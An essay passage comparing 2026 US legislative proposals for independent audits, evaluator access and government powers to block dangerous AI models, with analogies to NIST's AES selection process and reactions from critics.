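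Senator Adam Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) that the law should require independent monitors at every AI company. He introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The act's approval requirement comes closest to NIST's position in the AES contest, where a candidate needed a positive decision to advance.

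The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed provisions on access. The version introduced in July, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, would license the verification organisations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to retain one and give it unredacted materials and records "at any time". An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. Developers that denied access could be fined up to $1 million a day. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the minimum for this group, a full year of maximum fines would equal about 7% of revenue.

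Under the July version, the Secretary could restrict a model only after finding a present or impending risk that it could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. This reverses the burden of proof in the AES contest, where NIST could drop LOKI97 without showing that the attack was practical. A reviewer who had found gaps in a developer's safety case, but no imminent danger, could not have triggered an order under FRONTIER.

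The higher bar is reasonable in that stopping a product a company has spent billions on is drastic, and a government could use a vague power against companies it dislikes. But tests of AI models usually leave uncertainty, and a rule that requires proof of imminent danger would not stop most uncertain cases.

Reviewers would also have to judge whether the developer's precautions were "acceptable". The July version defined acceptable precautions as those sufficient for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk, so competent reviewers could disagree about the same evidence.

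### Anthropic's proposals and the critics

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws.

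Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The second criticism is plausible because the administration currently acts without a published threshold. Any statute with a strict threshold would make the administration's decisions more predictable, as Third Way wants, but would also rule out some of them.

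Amodei's November essay goes further than the leaked draft. It sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving their successors, and a slower pace of development. Amodei suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would allow a Level 1 audit and possibly a short Level 2 audit, though the first round of the AES contest took almost eight months. The government could block risky training, but embedded evaluators would have no veto. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

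*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is that a leading company will favour rules it can afford and its smaller competitors cannot. This justifies examining who would pay for each requirement, but it doesn't show that outside inspection is a bad idea, and several groups that sell no models want stricter rules than Anthropic does.

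In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want mandatory, independent audits against government standards, with states free to add their own rules. Supporters of federal legislation have been divided over state rules for months. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) judged an earlier federal draft the best framework yet proposed but harmful overall, because it would have overridden so many state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would still have barred states from adding requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks.

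Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary would probably have the power to halt a model but no evaluators inside the companies to warn that one was dangerous.
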